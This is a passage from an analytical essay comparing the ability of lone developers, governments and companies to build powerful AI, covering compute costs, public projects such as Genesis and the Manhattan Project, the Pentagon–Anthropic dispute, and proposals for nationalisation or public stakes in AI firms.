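As with DeepSeek's V3, the final training run is only a small part of what developers spend on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only around $500 million of it going to the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, spent $141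 million and $216 million on research computing over a year.

Costs at the frontier have grown since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, which a lone developer wouldn't have to do. Epoch AI also estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, less than the $50 billion to $60 billion that Huang quoted. It estimates that Google DeepMind had chips equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

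Staff are less of an obstacle than these sums suggest. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, while Google listed 941 for its first Gemini models. But many contributors worked on a model only part-time. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on it, which would make GPT-3 the work of about five full-time people and GPT-4 the work of about 57. Five people could plausibly have done the research for GPT-3 if somebody had given them the chips. The hardware cost for all of GPT-3's development was about $4 million, and for GPT-4's about $90 million.

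### How long it takes to catch up

Training gets cheaper as researchers find better algorithms. Suppose a frontier run costs $500 million and a lone developer can spend $50,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000. If the compute needed for the same result falls a-fold each year, that takes

log(10,000) / log(a) years.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. The table also shows results for rates twice and about five times as high. The last column adds a 38% yearly improvement in computing per dollar, the rate Cottier and colleagues used for chips.

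| Yearly fall in compute needed | Better algorithms alone | Better algorithms and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 6-fold | 5.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 16-fold | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |

These figures assume that the developer gets the run right without any experiments. If final runs take a tenth of a developer's spending on research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, only $5,000 of the $50,000 goes to the final run. At a rate of threefold a year, that adds about two years.

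Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported in early 2026 that he could train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for about $73. He estimated that the original run had cost about $43,000. The cost therefore fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips became cheaper. At that rate, a 10,000-fold fall would take about ten years. Few people had much reason to make GPT-2 cheaper to train, though, so costs may fall faster for models that customers still want.

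Companies use the better algorithms too. Suppose that a year later they spend $1 billion on a frontier run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching that model for $50,000 takes 9.0 years instead of 8.4. The lone developer gets better every year but falls further behind because the gap in spending grows. A lone developer who waited could get there first only if the companies stopped short of powerful AI for years, perhaps because governments forbade them to continue.

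Even well-funded followers take time to match the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million at the rental price and chip speed in the Grok 4 example. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the largest run at the start of 2027 will be about 20 times as large as Grok-3's.

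### Borrowing from larger developers

A small team can download an open-weight model and try to improve it instead of training one from scratch. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these models are only a few months to a year behind the frontier. This approach is the best version of Berglas's idea that a few programmers might finish the work. The team would save almost the entire cost of training, but it would need to find an improvement that companies with models at least as good had missed. It would also depend on other developers to keep releasing their models, and most of the best open-weight models come from companies.

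Denain and Wu explain that followers can also save on research by reading published papers, studying how a leading model behaves, or training their own model on its answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax put about 23% of its research computing into final runs, compared with about 10% at OpenAI, which fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments. But Z.ai's share was only about 12%, so the evidence is weak. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so it can't by itself put a developer in the lead.

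Volunteers could also combine their computers to train a model. But the chips have to exchange updates constantly, and home internet connections are far slower than the cables in a data centre. Researchers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train separately for a while before it shares its results. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and contributors on three continents used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens.

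Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for INTELLECT-1. Grok 4 used about 8,000 times as much. A volunteer project ten times the size of INTELLECT-1 would still be about 800 times too small to match it. If a gaming card contributed 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second, matching Grok 4 would take about 1.2 million cards running nonstop for 100 days. That many cards exist, but their owners would have to pay for the electricity, and the calculation leaves out the time cards would sit idle waiting for one another.

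### What research agents change

AI agents can now do much of the engineering that used to require a large staff. This helps small teams, but companies can run far more agents. If an agent costs $5 an hour, a team with $1 million could run about 23 of them nonstop for a year. *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using at least about a tenth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could run a tenth of the 33 million agents and gave 1% of its share to research, it would have 33,000 research agents.

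The company would have about 1,400 agents for each one the small team has. If the company has 1,000 human researchers and the team has five, the company's advantage in people is only 200 to one, so agents would widen the gap. A company can also use its newest model before selling it to anyone.

The number of agents may matter less if people still have to choose the questions and judge the results. Judging results was the weak point of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. If each researcher can supervise only 20 agents, 1,000 researchers can use at most 20,000. Anthropic has some of the best agents, yet it still seems to find people worth hiring. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that its staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to around 5,300.

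Good judgement doesn't require a data centre, and a brilliant researcher with 23 agents could test many more ideas than they could alone. That would help most with ideas that can be tested on a few chips, such as the learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind. He doubts that language models will find it by themselves and expects them to remain a research tool, like earlier ones. If he is wrong and agents can find it without much human guidance, whoever runs the most agents will most likely discover it first.

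## Are governments slower than companies at building advanced technology?

A rich government could easily pay for the chips and staff that a lone developer can't afford. People who doubt that it would build powerful AI before companies do usually argue that bureaucracy would make it too slow.

But companies have bureaucracies too. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson compared a Massachusetts office that issued driving licences with a nearby McDonald's. The restaurant served people much faster, although it had far more rules, including a 600-page manual that specified the order in which workers flip hamburgers. The licence office had outdated equipment and too few clerks. Wilson concluded that government agencies are hard to manage because legislatures, courts and other outsiders control much of their money, staffing and goals.

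### Where the delay comes from

Most American agencies depend on money that Congress grants for one year at a time, and they have to return what they haven't spent by 30 September, so unlike companies, they can't save up for a large purchase. They also start planning a budget about a year and a half before the year it covers. The cost of the largest AI training runs has roughly doubled every year, so an agency that requested the current cost of one would have only about a third of what it needed by the time the money arrived.

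Government purchasing is slow as well. According to Wilson, an agency usually has to advertise for bids, accept the lowest and hold a new competition for the next project, even if it's happy with its current supplier. A company can call a supplier it trusts.

Congress also decides how many people an agency may hire and what it may pay them, while other federal offices write the rules for choosing, promoting and firing them. Officials can't lawfully keep any of the money their agency saves. AI companies can pay researchers partly in stock, which may become worth millions of dollars if the work succeeds.

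Agencies answer to many people who want different things. FEE, a free-market think tank, published a review of Wilson's book that gives the example of an Army official whose job is to buy the best weapons, but who must by law also support small businesses. The review adds that agencies don't earn profits when they get something right, so they come to care more about avoiding mistakes than achieving results.

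This caution could be especially harmful in AI research, where many experiments fail. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of saving $500 million. A company that ran ten such experiments would spend $100 million and could expect nine failures and one success that saved $500 million. An official who had to explain the nine failures to a congressional committee might not run any of the experiments.

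### What an emergency can change

Wilson calls these rules political because legislatures impose them, and few officials would have chosen them. Congress could let the Defense Department hire and buy as freely as IBM. Wilson thought democratic politics ruled this out in practice, but an emergency can change the politics.

Congress can then grant money for several years at once and let agencies skip competitive bidding. It can also let them put their orders for scarce goods ahead of other buyers' orders, as the Defense Production Act does. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) notes that the government invoked that act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had a similar power. Agencies can also get around pay and hiring rules by working through contractors. In the Manhattan Project, the University of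 California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb.

The fear of visible failure is harder to suspend, but a war can make delay seem worse than waste. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of producing bomb material at the same time, although it might have needed only one. In peacetime, a legislator could easily have attacked this as wasteful. But an emergency doesn't help officials judge whether research is going well, whereas a company that sells AI learns this partly from its customers.

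### Five public projects and a private rocket

The record of large public projects is mixed. The table compares five of them with Falcon 9, a rocket developed by the private company SpaceX. Costs are approximate and not adjusted for inflation. The durations of the first two projects and the figures for the Strategic Computing Initiative come from *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020).

| Project | Time taken | Cost | Result |
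|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 3.5 years | $2 billion | Atomic bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo (US) | 8 years | $25 billion | First Moon landing in 1969 |
| ARPANET (US) | Under a year from the main contract to the first link in 1969 | $1 million for the main contract | A computer network that grew into the internet |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 10 years, from 1982 | $400 million | Experimental computers with little commercial success |
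| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 10 years, from 1983 | $1 billion | Some useful technology, but no general machine intelligence |
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | About 5 years | $300 million, by SpaceX's account | A rocket in use since 2010 |

The most direct comparison between public and private methods comes from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), which used a cost model to estimate what Falcon 9 would have cost under different approaches. The first estimates were $3.98 billion for NASA's traditional approach and $1.70 billion for a more commercial one. NASA staff then visited SpaceX and learned, among other things, that the company had reused more of an earlier rocket than they had thought. They lowered the estimates to $1.38 billion if the government repaid the company's costs plus a fee, and $443 million if it paid a fixed price.

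The traditional approach looks three times as expensive in NASA's revised figures, partly because the higher estimate includes about $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected costs, while the lower one excludes these items. Without them, the traditional approach would have cost about $900 million, roughly twice the lower estimate.

NASA ranked government oversight as the most important cause of the difference in cost, followed by unstable requirements. Yearly funding came last of six causes. This ranking fits Wilson's account and Hitch's criticism of contracts that cover a company's costs. But NASA's staff chose these causes as inputs to the model, so the estimates reflect what they already believed. The estimates also leave out schedules, so they are evidence that governments pay more, but not necessarily that they take longer.

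SpaceX also credited its small workforce and its practice of working in-house. It estimated that each dollar it sent to a subcontractor really cost $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. A private company that relied heavily on subcontractors would have the same problem.

### What set the successes apart

The kind of goal seems to matter more than wartime authority or having a single customer. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb that exploded, Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon, and ARPANET had to get computers at distant sites to exchange messages, so success was easy to check. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing projects aimed at far more intelligent machines, which nobody in the 1980s knew how to build. Wartime authority can't be the whole explanation because only the Manhattan Project had it. Having a single customer doesn't separate the successes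 from the failures, since one government sponsored each of the five projects.

Levin and Maas attribute the difference to a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the parts were. By 1942 physicists had identified the main engineering problems, so more money could speed up the work. DARPA, which ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, wrongly thought AI had reached the same stage. A company with the same money and beliefs would probably have failed too, so neither AI project is strong evidence about the effects of bureaucracy.

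The lack of a market also helped governments. No company was selling atomic bombs or trips to the Moon, and AT&T had shown little interest in the method that ARPANET used. But the Fifth Generation's specialised computers had to compete with ordinary ones, which improved every year because so many people bought them. A government AI project would now face similar competition.

AI probably has a much larger surface area today than it did in 1983. In 2020, Levin and Maas still thought powerful AI most likely needed more basic research before a huge engineering project could succeed. One of their reasons was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which investors would presumably have provided if they had seen a convincing plan. Anthropic's investors have since supplied far more than that. If those investors are right, a state could now speed up the work by spending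 more, but companies are already doing so. If AI still lacks a crucial idea, as Byrnes believes, extra money may not help states or companies much.

### What governments are building now

The main public AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, explains that the Department of Energy leads it and aims to make science twice as productive within ten years by using AI. That is a different kind of goal from that of the Manhattan Project, to which the mission has been compared. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes twelve of them, including a simulation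 of a fusion device and tools for designing enzymes. None of the twelve aims to build a general frontier model.

The mission's first year illustrates Wilson's point about money. The White House sought $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both houses of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Congress still hadn't agreed on a budget in late November 2026, so the department was operating at the previous year's funding levels until 11 December.

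Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department alone expected to provide over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in the next. Some Genesis money may not be new. Lockwood argues that the Energy Department was relabelling existing programmes when it announced $320 million for the mission in December 2025. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Even if all the money is new, $5 billion is only about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

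The gap in computing is even larger. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that Lux, the first computer dedicated to Genesis, opened in November, a little over a year after the chip maker AMD and the Energy Department agreed to build it. Lux has just over 4,000 AI chips. xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 chips, took just over four months to build. Berg and Ho say people usually consider even 16 months very impressive for a project like Colossus.

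Lux can perform at most about 2 × 10^19 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to train AI. At 35% of that speed, it would need about 2.3 years to perform as many operations as it took to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Only half of Lux's time goes to Genesis, so the mission would need about four and a half years.

A larger public computer could be much more competitive. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. If each chip were twice as fast as an H100, Solstice could match Grok 4's training compute in about three months. But Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that in July 2026 the laboratory was still asking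 companies how they could help build a centre with 100,000 chips, possibly the same machine. It expected the first phase to need at least $6 billion in private investment.

In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the fund would pay for only about 0.6 gigawatts of capacity, though the Commission hopes to attract private money too. Other public projects are much smaller. The computer maker HPE is building a €55 million computer in Stuttgart, with money from the European Union, the German government and the state of Baden-Württemberg.

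Switzerland's Apertus, one of the best-known publicly funded models, shows that public institutions can train a useful model, but it was never close to the frontier. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. Training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, and about one eightieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Apertus performed roughly as well as Meta's open models from 2024, though its developers put openness and support for many languages ahead of top scores.

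### China's mix of state and firm

China combines the company and government routes. Its government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it supports the industry with money and infrastructure. But the leading Chinese models come mainly from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Although state-owned telephone companies have invested in DeepSeek, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls it, so it looks more like a company with state support than a government project.

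The Chinese state has the top machine in a world ranking of supercomputers, but this doesn't show that it leads in computing for AI. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that the machine, LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, has about ten times the score of ORNL's Lux. But the ranking uses high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists a peak speed for Lux in AI training that is about 63 times its peak in high-precision arithmetic.

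In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, put China's announced infrastructure investments at about a quarter of a trillion dollars. They suggest that this could be the first big step towards a nationally coordinated effort to build superintelligence. The figure adjusts for lower prices in China, so it's higher than it would be at market exchange rates, and China may not spend all of it. Even at face value, it's about a third of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

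Harris and Harris also describe how a state could overtake a company without matching its research. If an American company came close to superintelligence, Chinese spies could copy its work, sabotage the company and give the stolen work to Chinese firms to finish. Harris and Harris base this scenario on interviews with national security professionals, most of them unnamed, so outsiders can't easily check how likely it is. China would also need enough chips to run the model and keep developing it. In this scenario, skill at spying matters more than building quickly, and companies would still do most of the research on both sides.

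### How big a crash programme could be

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated what the United States could achieve with a national AI project like the Manhattan Project. They assumed the government would pool private companies' computers and spend as large a share of GDP as earlier programmes did in their peak years. Matching the Manhattan Project's 0.4% would take about $122 billion a year. Their figure for Apollo is about $244 billion a year, based on all of NASA's peak spending, which was 0.8% of GDP. Levin and Maas put Apollo alone at about 0.4%.

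One of their estimates starts with $244 billion a year for three years. They assume that 80% of it pays for chips and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. That comes to about

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion = $779 billion

of chips at first-year prices. At 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, these chips could perform 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second. The project would run them for 100 days at 40% of full speed and use a lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

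Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales gives another estimate of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. From the two estimates, Berg and Ho conclude that a project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. That would be about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 400 times that used to train Grok 4.

Berg and Ho don't expect a lack of electricity to prevent this. They estimate that the computers would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas power in 2027. The government could use emergency powers to direct some of that electricity to the project. That estimate of 7.4 gigawatts depends heavily on newer chips using less energy, though. At the power use Berg and Ho give for current servers, the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips would need about 38 gigawatts.

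They also caution that developers have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that spending more doesn't always make those experiments faster. A crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might persuade the government to start a project but also cut off its chip supply, they add. By November 2026, the United States hadn't publicly started a project of this kind, so the 2027 date now looks too early.

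Private spending has also grown. In 2020, Levin and Maas assumed that a project on this scale, which they put at about $80 billion a year, would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Four companies plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, about nine times as much and about three times the Apollo-sized budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. Some of the $725 billion has nothing to do with AI.

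A state would gain more from pooling companies' computers than from matching their spending. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would make the largest project four to five times as big and bring training runs forward by about a year. But companies use many of their chips to serve customers, whose payments help fund new chips. If the government took all the chips for one training run, it would have to replace that income or accept slower growth later. Doing so would also end the competition that leads companies to try different methods.

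Security could also slow a public project. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States could protect one. They warn that many data-centre components come from China and could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and that replacing these suppliers would take years. They want the government to start building a secure site early because security is hard to add later. A company that accepts a greater risk of theft can build sooner, so a state project might fall behind even with an efficient bureaucracy.

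Berg and Ho estimate what is physically possible, assuming political support. Wilson's constraints would matter most in getting that support. The Senate's $468 million for Genesis is less than half a percent of a yearly budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so Congress would have to change its mind completely to spend that much, perhaps after an attack or a sudden advance by China.

### Whether a state would build or buy

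Even a government that badly wants powerful AI may not need to build it. Armies depend on electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, but governments mostly buy these from companies. Governments control the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leave the rest of the industry open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of their production.

Whether AI is more like electricity or a nuclear weapon depends on how much work remains after a company has trained a model. If an army has to add its own data, equipment and procedures before the model is useful, it can buy the same model as everyone else and keep only those additions secret. But if the model can plan operations or design weapons almost by itself, anyone who steals it gets most of the advantage. A state would then have good reason to control the training too. That might be feasible,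 because very few organisations can afford the chips, just as few could afford the plants that enriched uranium for the first bombs. The comparison with weapons is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because AI agents need less and less help.

So far the American government has mostly acted as a customer and partner. FedScoop reports that companies have pledged $2.5 billion to Genesis, partly in computing and access to their models. AMD paid part of the cost of the Lux computer and gets half of its time. These arrangements let the government avoid some of its own slowness, since a company raises the money and hires the engineers. NASA similarly bought flights on Falcon 9 instead of developing its own rocket.

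A state could also support companies in secret, which Levin and Maas consider one possible form of a crash programme. If such a company built powerful AI first, outsiders might credit private enterprise with work that the public had largely paid for. Governments also strengthen companies when they buy from them openly, because the revenue helps pay for the next model. These purchases also keep experts in training frontier models employed at companies, so a government that later decided to build its own model would have to hire them away or work through their employers.

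## Will governments leave powerful AI in private hands?

A company could do nearly all the work of building powerful AI and still not control it. A government could take over the company shortly before it finished, and would then be the first builder in name only. Or the government could leave the company in private hands and decide by law what the company may build and who may use it.

### How much control a state can take

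A state can have six roles in AI development, listed here from the least control to the most.

| The state's role | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Set terms for its own purchases, or stop buying | The company can refuse and sell to others |
| Regulator | Delay, restrict or ban a product | Courts can overturn its decisions |
| Supplier of land and power | Attach conditions to sites, electricity or public computers | The company can build elsewhere |
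| Shareholder | Collect profits and vote | A small stake carries few votes |
| Commander under emergency law | Order the company to serve the state first | Lawyers disagree about what it can demand |
| Owner | Choose the managers, the research and the customers | It may have to pay for the company, and staff can leave |

A state can control a company without owning it. Bostrom points out that the American government typically has no direct stake in weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, but it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, posts its own staff at their factories and can block foreign investors.

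A government that supplies AI companies can also become a part-owner. India's government gives domestic AI companies access to public computers and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts subsidies, stakes and export controls as forms of nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That definition seems too broad, because a company that is 5% state-owned can still choose its own research.

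### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold AI to the Pentagon but refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it if it refused.

It isn't clear that the act would have allowed this. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argued that the answer depended on what the government demanded, and that ambiguities in the law could help either side. For example, making Anthropic sell the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else would be a smaller demand than making it train a different one.

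Anthropic didn't give in, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

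The government had more immediate effect as a regulator. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, but a government that can make a company withdraw its best models has a lot of power over that company, even if it owns no shares.

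The Pentagon still couldn't make Anthropic change its terms, but it had other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to carry out its threat. Competition between AI companies therefore gives each some protection from a government takeover, and a company that pulled far ahead of its rivals would lose that protection.

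### The case for a takeover

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led project. He was partly right. Politicians openly discussed nationalisation in 2026, but most of their proposals were about sharing the profits, and few were about the government doing the research.

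Supporters of a government project often cite security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) refers to a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. This is a good argument for helping companies with security, but a government could do that without taking them over.

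A single project might also be able to take more care, because it wouldn't have to race other American companies. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if five teams know one another's capabilities and enmity (e) is 1, the average lead is a sixth, so the risk of disaster is about 83%. If four of those teams are American and merge, leaving one American and one Chinese project, the average lead doubles to a third and the risk falls to 67%.

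However, two states may be more hostile to each other than five companies are. If e is 0.5 among the five companies but 1 between the two states, the risk is about 67% both before and after the merger. This may slightly overstate the single project's risk, because pooling the companies' chips could give it a longer lead. Still, ending a race between companies helps less if it starts a more hostile one between governments.

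Some people also think that such an important technology should belong to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He wasn't asking for a takeover, though. Futurism quotes him as saying that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

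A government project would need its own protections against recklessness. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for such a project, without taking a position on whether the United States should have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever training compute rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause.

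For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and a government that had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule a board that wanted to stop.

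Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how a government might centralise AI without nationalising any company. Read literally, the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce goods and services, so he could direct so much of the country's computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

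### The case against

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes even small government stakes in AI companies. He argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition, whereas a government that owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and methods deserved support. He would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

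This objection is strong against a single state project, which might put most of its money into the wrong method, especially if powerful AI still needs a new idea. It is weaker against a government owning a small, non-voting stake in a company, because the government would have no say in the research.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with who would benefit from AI and have a say in it. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8%. Under his open global investment model, foreign governments and anyone with savings could buy shares in the companies developing AGI.

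Bostrom compares ownership of a state project with share ownership worldwide using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He calculates about 0.96 for a state project that all Americans share equally, and estimates around 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. The difference is small given how uncertain the estimate is, and both distributions are extremely unequal. He also doubts that Americans would really share control of a state project. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and even Harry Truman didn't know while he was vice president.

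Anthropic's ownership already resembles Bostrom's model in some ways. When the company listed in November 2026, its shareholders included the Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, which had gained roughly $20 billion by the end of the first day, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* reports that Singapore's state fund GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion. These funds have a claim on profits but very little control, because Anthropic's founders and its trust make most of the decisions that shareholders would normally make.

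Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier targets for a government takeover than weapons makers, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and automating many others' jobs. Broad ownership might still protect them, because politicians, pension funds and foreign states that held shares would lose money from a seizure and so have reason to oppose it.

He also suggests legal and technical protections. A company could keep some data centres abroad, or let other countries hold digital keys to its American ones. Suppose nine countries hold keys, and the data centres run only while at least four of them keep approving. If the United States seized the company, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding approval. The US government seems very unlikely to agree to this, since it restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June and would be letting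 foreign governments switch off the computers that run them.

Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. With several, progress is probably faster and customers keep more of the benefit. A single company could slow down for safety without losing its lead, but the government would have to ban its rivals or force them to merge with it. A government takeover would then be more tempting, since the state would need to seize only one company, which it had already made dominant.

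Bostrom considers two models for an international AI project. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a joint project of many governments. Intelsat, which built a global satellite network, gave its member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. He doubts that a similar AI project could match companies' speed or keep secrets with staff from all over the world. It might not end the race either. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival network with other socialist countries.

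### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own a 50% stake in the big AI companies through a national wealth fund. Fortune (2026) describes a "stock tax" that would collect shares from the companies. Altman met Sanders on 3 June and rejected the 50% figure, according to Workers' Voice (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

Two days later Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) adds that under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, and that Anthropic was not taking part. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds.

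A company may benefit from giving the government shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, think the companies offering shares expect to get back more than they give up, because the government would adopt policies that protect its investment. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) The gift could also serve as insurance. If giving up 5% of a company reduces the chance of losing half of it by more than 10 percentage points, the shareholders gain on average.

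Critics worry about the same incentives. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a safety rule that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost the public fund $7.5 billion, or $75 billion if the government owned half. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, warned of "cronyism" once Washington became an investor in the companies it regulates. Kalash would therefore put any stake in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, and keep it away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

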